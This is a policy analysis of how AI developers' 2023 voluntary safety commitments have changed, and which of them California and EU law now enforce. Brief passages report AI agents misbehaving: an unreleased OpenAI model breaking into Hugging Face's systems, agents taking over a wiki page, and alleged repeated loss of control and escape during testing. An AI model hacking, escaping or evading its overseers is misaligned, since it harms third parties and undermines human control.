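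Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them has weak safeguards. That situation is quite likely, and a pause would hurt Anthropic the most there. However, Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

In exchange, Anthropic added a public list of safety goals and a detailed report every three to six months on the risks of its models. It must get an outside review only if the public version of a report covering a highly capable model leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps govern the company asks for a review.

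Williams and Freund initially disliked Anthropic's rewrite but came to see it more favorably. They argue that the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because admitting it could force an expensive pause. They had also doubted that the company would ever pause. Still, they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

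Removing the promise was a real change, even if Anthropic was only stating more clearly what its policy had always been. The old version allowed exceptions, and Anthropic could revise it at any time. But many people had read the promise as binding, and according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic did not correct them. A promise that the public takes as firm puts pressure on a company even if a footnote weakens it.

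Anthropic's explanation is some of the most direct evidence that politics mattered. In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) named three problems: it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the higher safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve alone, and there was "an anti-regulatory political climate". It added that safety discussions had made little headway at the federal level.

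Anthropic had hoped for government action that would make its rivals adopt similar safeguards, whereas the usual theory is that companies fear regulation. When that action became unlikely, keeping the promise alone seemed to put the company at a greater disadvantage. This explanation is plausible because the old policy already tied Anthropic's safeguards to what rivals did, although a company has an obvious motive to blame the government and its competitors for its own retreat.

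### Clauses about rivals

The three developers with the longest-running frameworks have all linked some safeguards to the conduct of other companies.

| Date | Company | What the clause allowed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Lowering safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without similar protections |
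| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Making its adoption of some measures depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Adjusting safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Starting from a lower level of safeguards and raising it if rivals do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead |

OpenAI can use its clause only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly admits that it is making the change. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's.

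Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on an invented scale, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that rate 4. If the other conditions were met, OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 5 but not to 3. If the rival then lowered its safeguards to 2, OpenAI could go to 3. The clause would slow a race to the bottom, but the least careful developer would still determine how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards.

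Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, before the presidential election and three months before the government withdrew. The company may have anticipated a change in policy, but competition is a simpler explanation. Anthropic also promised that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. It no longer makes that exact promise, but if it justifies going ahead by comparing itself with rivals, its risk reports must describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

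OpenAI changed its rule for releasing models when it added its clause about rivals. According to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), the company had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. It can now release a model with "high" capability if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is partly a clearer statement of the old policy, and a smaller change than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. A dangerous model with good safeguards could have passed under either rule. Whether the new rule is also weaker depends on how OpenAI interprets "sufficiently".

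### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "critical" level for hacking (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). This tested one of the company's most demanding promises. Its framework had committed it to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune (2026).

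OpenAI partly paused its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. A significant number of other projects involving Astra also stopped until they could meet stricter security standards, but some of Astra's training continued under the new controls. Whether OpenAI fully kept its promise depends on whether a model that "may" have reached the critical level counts as having reached it.

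OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became that capable. On 18 August 2026 it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The pause was OpenAI's first over safety. It came 19 months after the government withdrew and caused what the company called "great cost and delays" to its research. New monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This is evidence against the idea that a company will drop any expensive promise once the sponsor has gone.

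But OpenAI was also under other pressures. Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which brought a lot of bad publicity. The government had also become more interested in AI and hacking, and had set up its program for early access to such models two months before. OpenAI said the new safeguards were not simply a reaction to the break-in. Even so, it was acting after an alarming incident, when officials were paying attention again, and it might have acted differently in 2025.

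### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework has grown more detailed. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation to the dangers it covers, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. Both companies faced the same change of government, so they probably acted differently because of their own views of the risk or of coming European rules. Google DeepMind (2025) also wrote that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a danger threshold, and in April 2026 it added a new kind of capability level to track.

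Meta published its first framework in February 2025, promising to stop developing a model if it found a critical risk it could not reduce. xAI published a draft the same month and a final version in August. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI in weakening or dropping promises to pause.

### What the dates can show

Within a month of the revocation of Biden's order, Google DeepMind had updated its framework and Meta and xAI had published theirs for the first time. An earlier deadline explains this timing much better than the government's withdrawal does, since companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised frameworks in time for an AI summit in Paris that February.

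The withdrawal could not have caused changes that companies made months earlier, unless they expected it. For later changes, it is only one of several possible causes. Between January 2025 and mid-2026, competition increased, new laws took effect, models became far more capable, and companies learned from using their own policies. The withdrawal and these other developments affected all the leading American developers at once, so there is no similar group of companies that kept its sponsor to compare them with.

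The biggest retreat was from promises to pause, which companies had made in their own frameworks. The White House never sponsored those promises, so it could only have affected them indirectly, through the prospect of regulation. Its withdrawal would be a likely cause if companies had instead weakened the White House commitments while keeping similar promises that had other sponsors or none.

### Protecting model weights

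Anthropic has strengthened its security since the sponsor withdrew. In May 2025 it put its third level of safeguards into effect for the first time. The security part is meant to make model weights highly secure against thieves who do not work for a government. Anthropic expected this part to require about 5–10% of employees to work on security or related matters, which is a large recurring cost.

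The same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers the level had to protect against. The level had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's list of policy changes. From 14 May it excluded all insiders working for a state, as well as "sophisticated" insiders, whom the company defined as people who have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. These people are among the most likely to be able to steal the weights, and the White House commitments specifically mention insider threats.

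Anthropic argued that someone seeking help with a biological or chemical weapon was more likely to trick the model into answering than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it anyway. That may be right. The company may also have been unable to meet the broader standard in time. The sponsor's absence is a less convincing explanation, since the White House had never checked anyone's security. Anthropic still promised protection against insiders with less access, so it did not abandon the 2023 commitment.

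Anthropic retreated further on its commitments to future security. Its May 2025 policy required protection against theft by the most capable governments before the company could train or use a model that dramatically sped up AI research. Since February 2026, Anthropic has treated security at roughly that level only as a recommendation for the whole industry. It cited a RAND report that called an even higher level "currently not possible". Williams and Freund note that the company did not lower any of its existing protections.

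OpenAI also tightened its security in 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. It isolated riskier work from the internet and from its other systems, and began testing these barriers continuously. The break-in is the obvious cause, although OpenAI also cited Astra's abilities.

Both companies have kept or improved the protections they had already built, much as chemical plants kept their treatment equipment after the 33/50 program. Anthropic has become less willing to promise protections it has not yet built.

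### Bug reports, marks and research

According to Anthropic's July 2026 account of its voluntary commitments, the company still pays outsiders to find flaws in its ordinary security and in the filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic also says it remains a member of the Frontier Model Forum, which announced plans in 2026 to share information with a wider range of organizations. Anthropic wrote the account to show that it keeps its promises, so it is better evidence that a program exists than that it works well.

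The commitment to mark AI-generated content may matter more to Anthropic now than it did in 2023, because its Claude models, which mainly produce text, can now speak. Anthropic probably hasn't broken its promise by leaving Claude's speech unmarked, since the 2023 text exempts the default voices of AI assistants. The company says it has explored watermarking with others and is preparing to comply with laws on marking AI content by their deadlines. Its plans appear to depend more on the law than on the pledge.

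OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it was on the steering committee of C2PA, a group that sets a standard for recording where digital content comes from. It was also supporting state bills on the subject in Florida and California. A common standard lets other websites and programs read the marks a company adds to its content, which gives the company a reason to keep adding them without a government sponsor.

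Anthropic has expanded its research on AI's effects on society. In February 2025, a few weeks after the government withdrew, Anthropic published the first edition of its Economic Index, which measures how people use AI at work. It had published five more by July 2026. In June 2026 it announced a $200 million fund for research and trials on the economic effects of AI. It also says it is still researching discrimination, one of the subjects in the 2023 commitment. The Economic Index both informs the public and promotes the company's products, so Anthropic might well have started it without any pledge.

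### The government's remaining role as a tester

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models, and this part of the old arrangement with the government survived. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, but it kept working with both companies. In September 2025, OpenAI said CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer, and that the company had fixed them. Anthropic's July 2026 account still lists CAISI among the organizations that test its models independently.

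The companies therefore never lost government involvement entirely, so continued testing is weak evidence of what they would do without it. The arrangement also benefits both sides, because the government learns what the newest models can do and the companies get expert help they might have trouble finding elsewhere.

However, Anthropic has removed a related promise from its policy. In May 2025 it still promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than the company's second level of safeguards, but the July 2026 version doesn't include this. The company may still notify the government, particularly as it works with CAISI and now has legal duties to report, but outsiders can no longer cite the promise if it doesn't.

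### Late and missing safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It described the release as experimental and said it would publish a report when the model became generally available. Within days it made the model free to anyone using its Gemini app. Google published the report in mid-April, about three weeks after the first release but before general availability in June. In August 2025, sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting its public commitments.

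Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on a popular chatbot leaderboard at release, so on almost any reading it was covered by the White House commitment on public reports. The 2023 text has no exception for models labeled "experimental". Google kept its promise to publish a report, but only after the release.

Other companies were late too, and one of the longest delays occurred while Biden was still president.

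| Product | Company | Released | Delay before the safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | About 12 weeks |
| Deep research | OpenAI | February 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 2025 | No separate report |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | About 6 weeks |

OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need its own report because it was not a frontier model. The scope of the 2023 commitments is unclear enough to allow this argument. The day after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI promised to continue publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". Its past examples included GPT-4o and deep research, although it had published both reports weeks after releasing the products.

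These cases were the ones that attracted attention, so they don't show that lateness became more common after January 2025. Testing that would require comparing the delays for every major release before and after that date. GPT-4o shows that a company could be very late while the pledges' government sponsor was still active. xAI never signed the 2023 commitments, so its delay with Grok 4 can't reflect weaker loyalty to them. Pressure to release quickly is the most likely cause in most of these cases.

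Publishing a safety report with each new model also doesn't ensure that the public hears about problems that appear after release. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it. The 2023 commitment on public reports covers new models rather than incidents, so OpenAI may not have broken it.

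### The other signatories

Far less is known about companies outside the leading group. By March 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had published safety frameworks, according to Williams and Freund. Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia, which also signed the 2023 commitments, were among them. Amazon, Cohere and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, just after the government withdrew, but all three had promised in Seoul to do so. Their frameworks are better evidence that companies respond to a specific deadline than that they kept to the White House pledges.

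IBM became much more transparent, judging by the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In April 2025, Adobe launched a public trial of an app that lets people attach a record of origin to their images. Adobe sells tools to photographers and designers, many of whom want credit for their work, so it has a commercial reason to keep developing these records.

A change in a company's business can also leave its pledge with little to apply to. Inflection lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024 and turned to selling AI services to businesses. Scale AI, which mainly supplies data to other developers, sold almost half of its equity to Meta in June 2025. If either company publishes no new safety reports, the reason may be that it has no powerful new model to report on.

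Apple, Palantir, Salesforce and Stability AI have received little comparable scrutiny, and Apple had published few safety practices that it could abandon. Any of the four could have stopped red-teaming in 2025 without outsiders noticing.

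## Which pledges are now backed by law

California and the European Union now require some of the conduct that companies pledged in 2023, but Congress has not turned the commitments into law. For the largest developers, the California and EU laws cover three of the eight commitments fairly well: protecting model weights, marking AI-generated content and publishing a report with each new model. They partly cover testing and information sharing. The commitments on bounties, research and socially useful AI remain mostly voluntary.

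### Laws that enforce a company's own policy

A safety law can set a standard, such as a limit on how much of a chemical a factory may release, or it can leave the standard to the company and require it only to publish a policy and follow it. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and effective January 2026, mostly takes the second approach.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires each "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage because a model gave expert help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control.

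The duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Adobe, Apple and Salesforce earn far more than that, but the duty may not apply to them because they may never have used that much computing power to train a model. The law also doesn't cover equally dangerous models trained with less computing power.

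SB 53 requires the framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside testing and the security of unreleased weights. It doesn't specify where the thresholds should be or how strong the security should be. The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). That section doesn't require the company to publish the change before acting on it, so outsiders might learn of a weaker rule only after the company has released a model under it.

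Still, a company that breaks its own framework now risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it.

The risk of a penalty gives companies a reason to promise less in legally enforceable documents. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a compliance document separate from their voluntary safety frameworks. If SB 53 applies to the compliance document, promises made only in the voluntary framework may not be enforceable under the law. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 amounts to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

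Legislators built on what companies already did. SB 53's opening findings note that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported enough. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign law and company policies, found that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. Theory suggests that voluntary pledges can reduce the demand for regulation. In California, they also gave legislators something to copy, although the law requires little more than the leading companies had already promised.

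California legislators cut independent audits, among other provisions, from SB 53, according to a State Assembly analysis. The law therefore does not require the outside auditors promised in the 2026 Accord. The analysis also lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters, which fits the company's complaint that it could not keep up expensive safeguards alone.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to implement, publish and follow a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. But the state's Department of Financial Services gained broad power to write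 further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York could therefore become stricter than California without passing another law.

### The European approach

The EU's AI Act comes closer to setting a standard. Since August 2025 it has placed extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in Europe. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The company must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and provide "adequate" cybersecurity. "Adequate" is vague, but the European Commission can reject a company's interpretation and fine the company.

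The Commission has been able to fine these companies since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53. Models that were already on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories write their own safety framework, follow it and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The Code is more specific than SB 53 about what these documents must contain. For example, signatories must always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation.

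Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it, so it has to show by other means that it complies. The same would be true of a company that left the Code, which makes the Code sturdier than the White House pledges.

### The eight commitments in turn

The 2023 pledge on testing covered more dangers than the new laws do. SB 53 and the European Code both cover weapons and hacking, but SB 53 doesn't cover bias, and the Code doesn't include it among its four compulsory subjects. SB 53 also doesn't require companies to use outside testers. A company must describe its approach to using them and report how far they were involved, so it could apparently report that they had no part in testing a model.

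On information sharing, SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires companies to share what they learn with competitors, which the pledge also covered.

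SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls and materially increased the risk of catastrophe. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California alleged that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 may not have required the company to report most of these episodes.

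SB 53 closely matches the 2023 pledge on model weights. It requires a large developer to describe and follow its practices for protecting unreleased weights against "internal or external parties", and the pledge also mentioned insiders. The AI Act sets a general standard of adequate cybersecurity.

Neither law requires rewards for people who find flaws. SB 53 makes developers give the public a way to contact them and protects certain employees who report dangers, but a company could close its bounty program without breaking either rule.

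The law now covers the commitment to mark AI-generated content more fully than any other. Another California law, SB 942, requires makers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in pictures, video and sound, and to offer the public a free tool to check whether content came from their system. The 2023 White House pledge had the same two parts. SB 942's start date was postponed once, to 2 August 2026. The AI Act's marking duty began to apply to new systems on the same day and includes text, which the pledge left out. The Commission had proposed a later date for systems already on the market.

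SB 53 also makes the promised public reports mandatory. A developer must publish its report by the time it releases a new frontier model, and a large developer must include the results of its tests for catastrophic risk. If the law had applied in March 2025, Google would have had trouble justifying its three-week delay in publishing a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, assuming the model was large enough to count. SB 53 exempts releases made mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so Google might have pointed to its "experimental" label. But that argument would have been hard to maintain once anyone could use the model for free in the Gemini app.

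The seventh commitment is partly backed by law. Privacy law and rules on children's data have bound companies since before 2023, but no law in this group requires a company to study AI's effects on society or to empower its trust and safety teams. The eighth commitment, to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer, has no legal equivalent.

| Coverage | Commitment | Main duty | Who must comply | Maximum penalty |
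|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by law | Model weights | SB 53, since January 2026, and the AI Act, since August 2025 | Large frontier developers, and makers of models with systemic risk in Europe | $1 million per violation in California, and 3% of revenue or €15 million in the EU |
| Covered by law | Marking content | SB 942 and the AI Act, both from August 2026 | Makers of widely used AI systems in California, and of systems that generate content in Europe | $5,000 per violation per day in California, and 3% of revenue or €15 million in the EU |
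| Covered by law | Public reports | SB 53, since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with fuller reports from large ones | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| Partly covered | Testing | SB 53 and the AI Act, for severe risks | As for model weights | As for model weights |
| Partly covered | Information sharing | Incident reports to California and the EU | Frontier developers, and makers of models with systemic risk in Europe | As for model weights, though California's penalty applies only to large developers |
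| Company's word | Bounties | None | None | None |
| Company's word | Research on risks to society | None for research, though privacy and children's laws apply | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |
| Company's word | Help with society's problems | None | None | None |

The table lists conduct as "covered" even if the law does not bind all sixteen companies. For example, a signatory that only adapts other developers' models may have to mark content without having to protect weights or publish risk assessments under SB 53.

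### How California could act on a broken promise

Suppose a large developer promises in its SB 53 framework that outside biologists will test every new frontier model before release. If the company then released a model without that testing, it could face a case for breaking the promise.

1. The company releases a model before the biologists have finished. It has now failed to comply with its own framework.
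2. SB 53 requires a report at release on the tests, their results and the part that outsiders played. The company writes that outside experts completed their tests, which is a false statement about its compliance.
3. An employee who works on safety incidents tells the Attorney General. The law forbids the company to retaliate if the employee had good reason to believe that it broke SB 53.
4. The Attorney General sues. If the court finds one violation for the broken promise and another for the false report, the company pays at most $2 million.

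The company has a defense against the charge of false reporting if its staff made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. This defense doesn't cover the broken promise. But if the company had deleted the promise before the release and published its reasons in time, the missing tests would not have violated the framework.

The penalty is also small for companies of this size. The law treats a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and $2 million is only 0.4% of that. If waiting for the biologists would have cost $20 million in lost sales, the penalty alone would not have made waiting worthwhile. Publicity and the cost of a lawsuit might matter more.

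The nearest real example so far was a dispute over wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with this rating, and that the company did not appear to have put them in place.

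OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework but also called the wording "ambiguous", according to Fortune. In its safety report on the model, the company had interpreted the rule as requiring the extra safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, the company would have broken no promise that could be punished. Vague language can therefore benefit a company that writes its own rules, both because it has to do less to comply and because a regulator later has to prove what the rules meant. Three months after the allegation, OpenAI published its separate compliance framework, which may make it harder to bring a similar case over the voluntary framework.

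### Deceptive business practices

A company can also break general consumer law by misleading the public about its safety practices, even if no AI law covers them. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, the agency has to establish three things:

- the company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers;
- consumers who were misled had interpreted it reasonably;
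- the matter was important enough to affect their choices, such as whether to buy the product.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. For a first offense, however, it usually obtains an order rather than a fine, and the company faces heavy penalties only if it violates that order. Facebook settled charges over broken privacy promises this way in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the order.

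The FTC has also enforced promises that companies made in a voluntary program. Under Privacy Shield, US companies could publicly promise to follow rules for handling personal data from Europe. The EU's highest court struck down the arrangement in July 2020. Six months later, the FTC accused Flo Health, which makes a period-tracking app, of breaking the Privacy Shield rules and its own privacy promises, and the company settled. The conduct predated the ruling, so the case shows only that ending a program doesn't erase liability for earlier deception. Privacy Shield's rules were also much more precise than most of the White House pledges.

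The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over the 2023 commitments. It would first need a statement clear enough to be proved true or false, such as "We have tested this model for help with biological weapons." A promise to prioritize research on social risks doesn't specify how much research, so a company could cite almost any project as compliance. Even a precise promise about the future may not be deceptive if the company meant it and later changed its mind, particularly if it announced the change. A company faces more legal risk if it stops testing but still has a web page claiming that it tests.

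State attorneys general have been more active. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices law and other laws. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the state accuses them of releasing ChatGPT while knowing that it was harmful to users. Florida is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The case concerns children's safety, a subject of the seventh commitment, but Florida did not need a White House pledge to bring it.

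California's suit followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California served a subpoena at the end of September and sued in mid-November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking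 spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation.

The first page of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. These older laws may suit the case better because they let the state ask for a court order to fix the danger, and they don't depend on whether the attack meets SB 53's narrow definition of an incident or on what OpenAI's framework promised. If California wins, laws written long before AI pledges existed may turn out to be the most effective legal backing for a company's safety claims.

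A regulator can also negotiate a promise directly. In October 2025, California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for concessions, including an assurance that the company would prioritize safety, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The state had leverage because it oversees charities and OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit, but it has no similar leverage over most of the other signatories.

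### Statements to investors

Securities law protects people who buy and sell shares. Investors who sue for fraud generally have to show that:

- the company made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors;
- it knew the statement was false or was reckless about it;
- they relied on the statement when they bought or sold shares;
- they lost money because of it.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on a false claim or lost money because of it. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. The claims were about the firms' current practices, which made them easier to disprove than a promise to be careful.

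Courts often treat broad statements of principle as too vague for investors to rely on. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had defrauded investors by promoting its ethics code while its chief executive was breaking it. The court considered the code aspirational. Courts would probably treat much of the 2023 text the same way. An investor would have a stronger case if a company reported completing specific security tests that it had skipped, and then lost much of its market value after a theft.

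### Federal attempts to override state law

The US laws in the table might not last. SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and both the White House and members of Congress have proposed overriding it.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so these laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress bar states from regulating AI development. The proposal would still let states enforce general fraud and consumer protection laws, Biometric Update reported. Under that plan, California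 could lose SB 53 but would probably keep the law behind its suit against OpenAI.

Two drafts in Congress would replace state rules with federal ones. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft that would suspend state AI laws, including part of SB 942, for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also create federal requirements for frontier models. In a legal commentary, LawAI opposed the draft as written but said that a version with a narrower override and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

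Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026.

An override could therefore leave the pledges with more legal backing or less, depending on what replaces the state laws. The European duties would still apply, but only to companies that offer their models in Europe.

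### Has the law released companies from their promises?

The companies said they intended to keep the 2023 commitments until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. Whether this has happened depends on how one reads the clause.

| Reading of the clause | Has it taken effect? |
|---|---|
| Only federal law counts | No, for any commitment |
| State and foreign laws count, but must cover the commitments as a whole | No, because bounties and research, among others, remain uncovered |
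| State and foreign laws count, and each commitment can lapse separately | Probably for marking content, and arguably for public reports and model weights at companies that the laws cover |

The White House was speaking about American policy, so the text most naturally refers to federal law, though other readings are possible. No signatory appears to have claimed that any law has released it from its pledges.

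Under the third reading, a company could end up with neither a pledge nor a California duty to mark AI pictures. This would happen if it treated its promise as having ended when SB 942 took effect and Congress then suspended the law's marking requirement. The clause has no provision for reviving the promise. A law may also replace only part of a pledge, as compulsory greenhouse gas reporting did with Climate Leaders. A developer that treated SB 53 as replacing its whole testing pledge could stop testing for bias without breaking that law.

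## How outsiders can check whether a pledge is still kept

Outsiders can check online whether a company still publishes safety reports. To check whether it still protects its model weights, they need access that only the company can grant. Most of the other 2023 commitments are harder to check than the first and easier than the second. For these, outsiders have to combine several kinds of evidence, because each kind can mislead on its own.

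### Comparing versions of a company's pages

A change in a company's promises often leaves a trace online. A checker can look for it in four steps:

1. Collect copies of the relevant page from a web archive, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine.
2. Compare the copies with software that marks every added or deleted word.
3. Record the last copy that contains the promise and the first that doesn't. The company made the change between those two dates.
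4. Look for a public explanation, and ask the company if there isn't one.

Outsiders can't tell whether a company still keeps a pledge just by checking whether the pledge is on its website. When the 2023 commitments disappeared from Anthropic's website, one of the company's founders said it still intended to honor them. A company can also stop keeping a promise but leave it on its website for years.

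Archives have gaps too. If one copy dates from 1 January 2025 and the next from 1 March, the copies don't show whether the company changed the page before or after the government withdrew. A company's own list of changes can help, but it may be incomplete, as one reviewer warned about OpenAI's 2025 framework.

### Matching release dates with report dates

Outsiders can check a promise to publish something with each new model, such as a safety report, by listing every release and counting the days between it and the report's first appearance. An archived copy is better evidence of when the report first appeared than the date printed on it, because companies revise these documents.

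Whether a safety report is late depends on what counts as a release. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came about three weeks after the model's first release but before general availability. Counting from the first day ordinary people could use the model is better, because the risks to them begin then. A checker should choose the definition before looking at any dates.

The method can't detect models that a company uses only internally. A punctual report may also contain very little.

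### Reading outside testers' own accounts

When a company reports that outsiders tested its model, the testers may have published their own account. Anyone checking the pledge should find out which version the testers used, when they tested it, what they could see and who could edit their account, and then compare their conclusions with the company's.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report after seeing a private version of it and a good deal of other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. AI that automates AI research isn't one of the dangers in the 2023 commitments, but the same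 kind of review would work for tests on hacking or biological weapons.

Readers can rarely tell how much a developer has shaped a tester's account. According to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts whose terms few outsiders see, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A tester that wants access to the developer's next model also has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

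### Using documents that the law requires

Under California's SB 53, outsiders can compare a company's safety framework with the report it had to publish by the day it released a model. They can list what the framework in force that day promised for that kind of model, then look for each item in the report.

The Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex began with a similar comparison of documents. This method can expose a contradiction, but it can't settle what an ambiguous promise means or whether the company's report is true.

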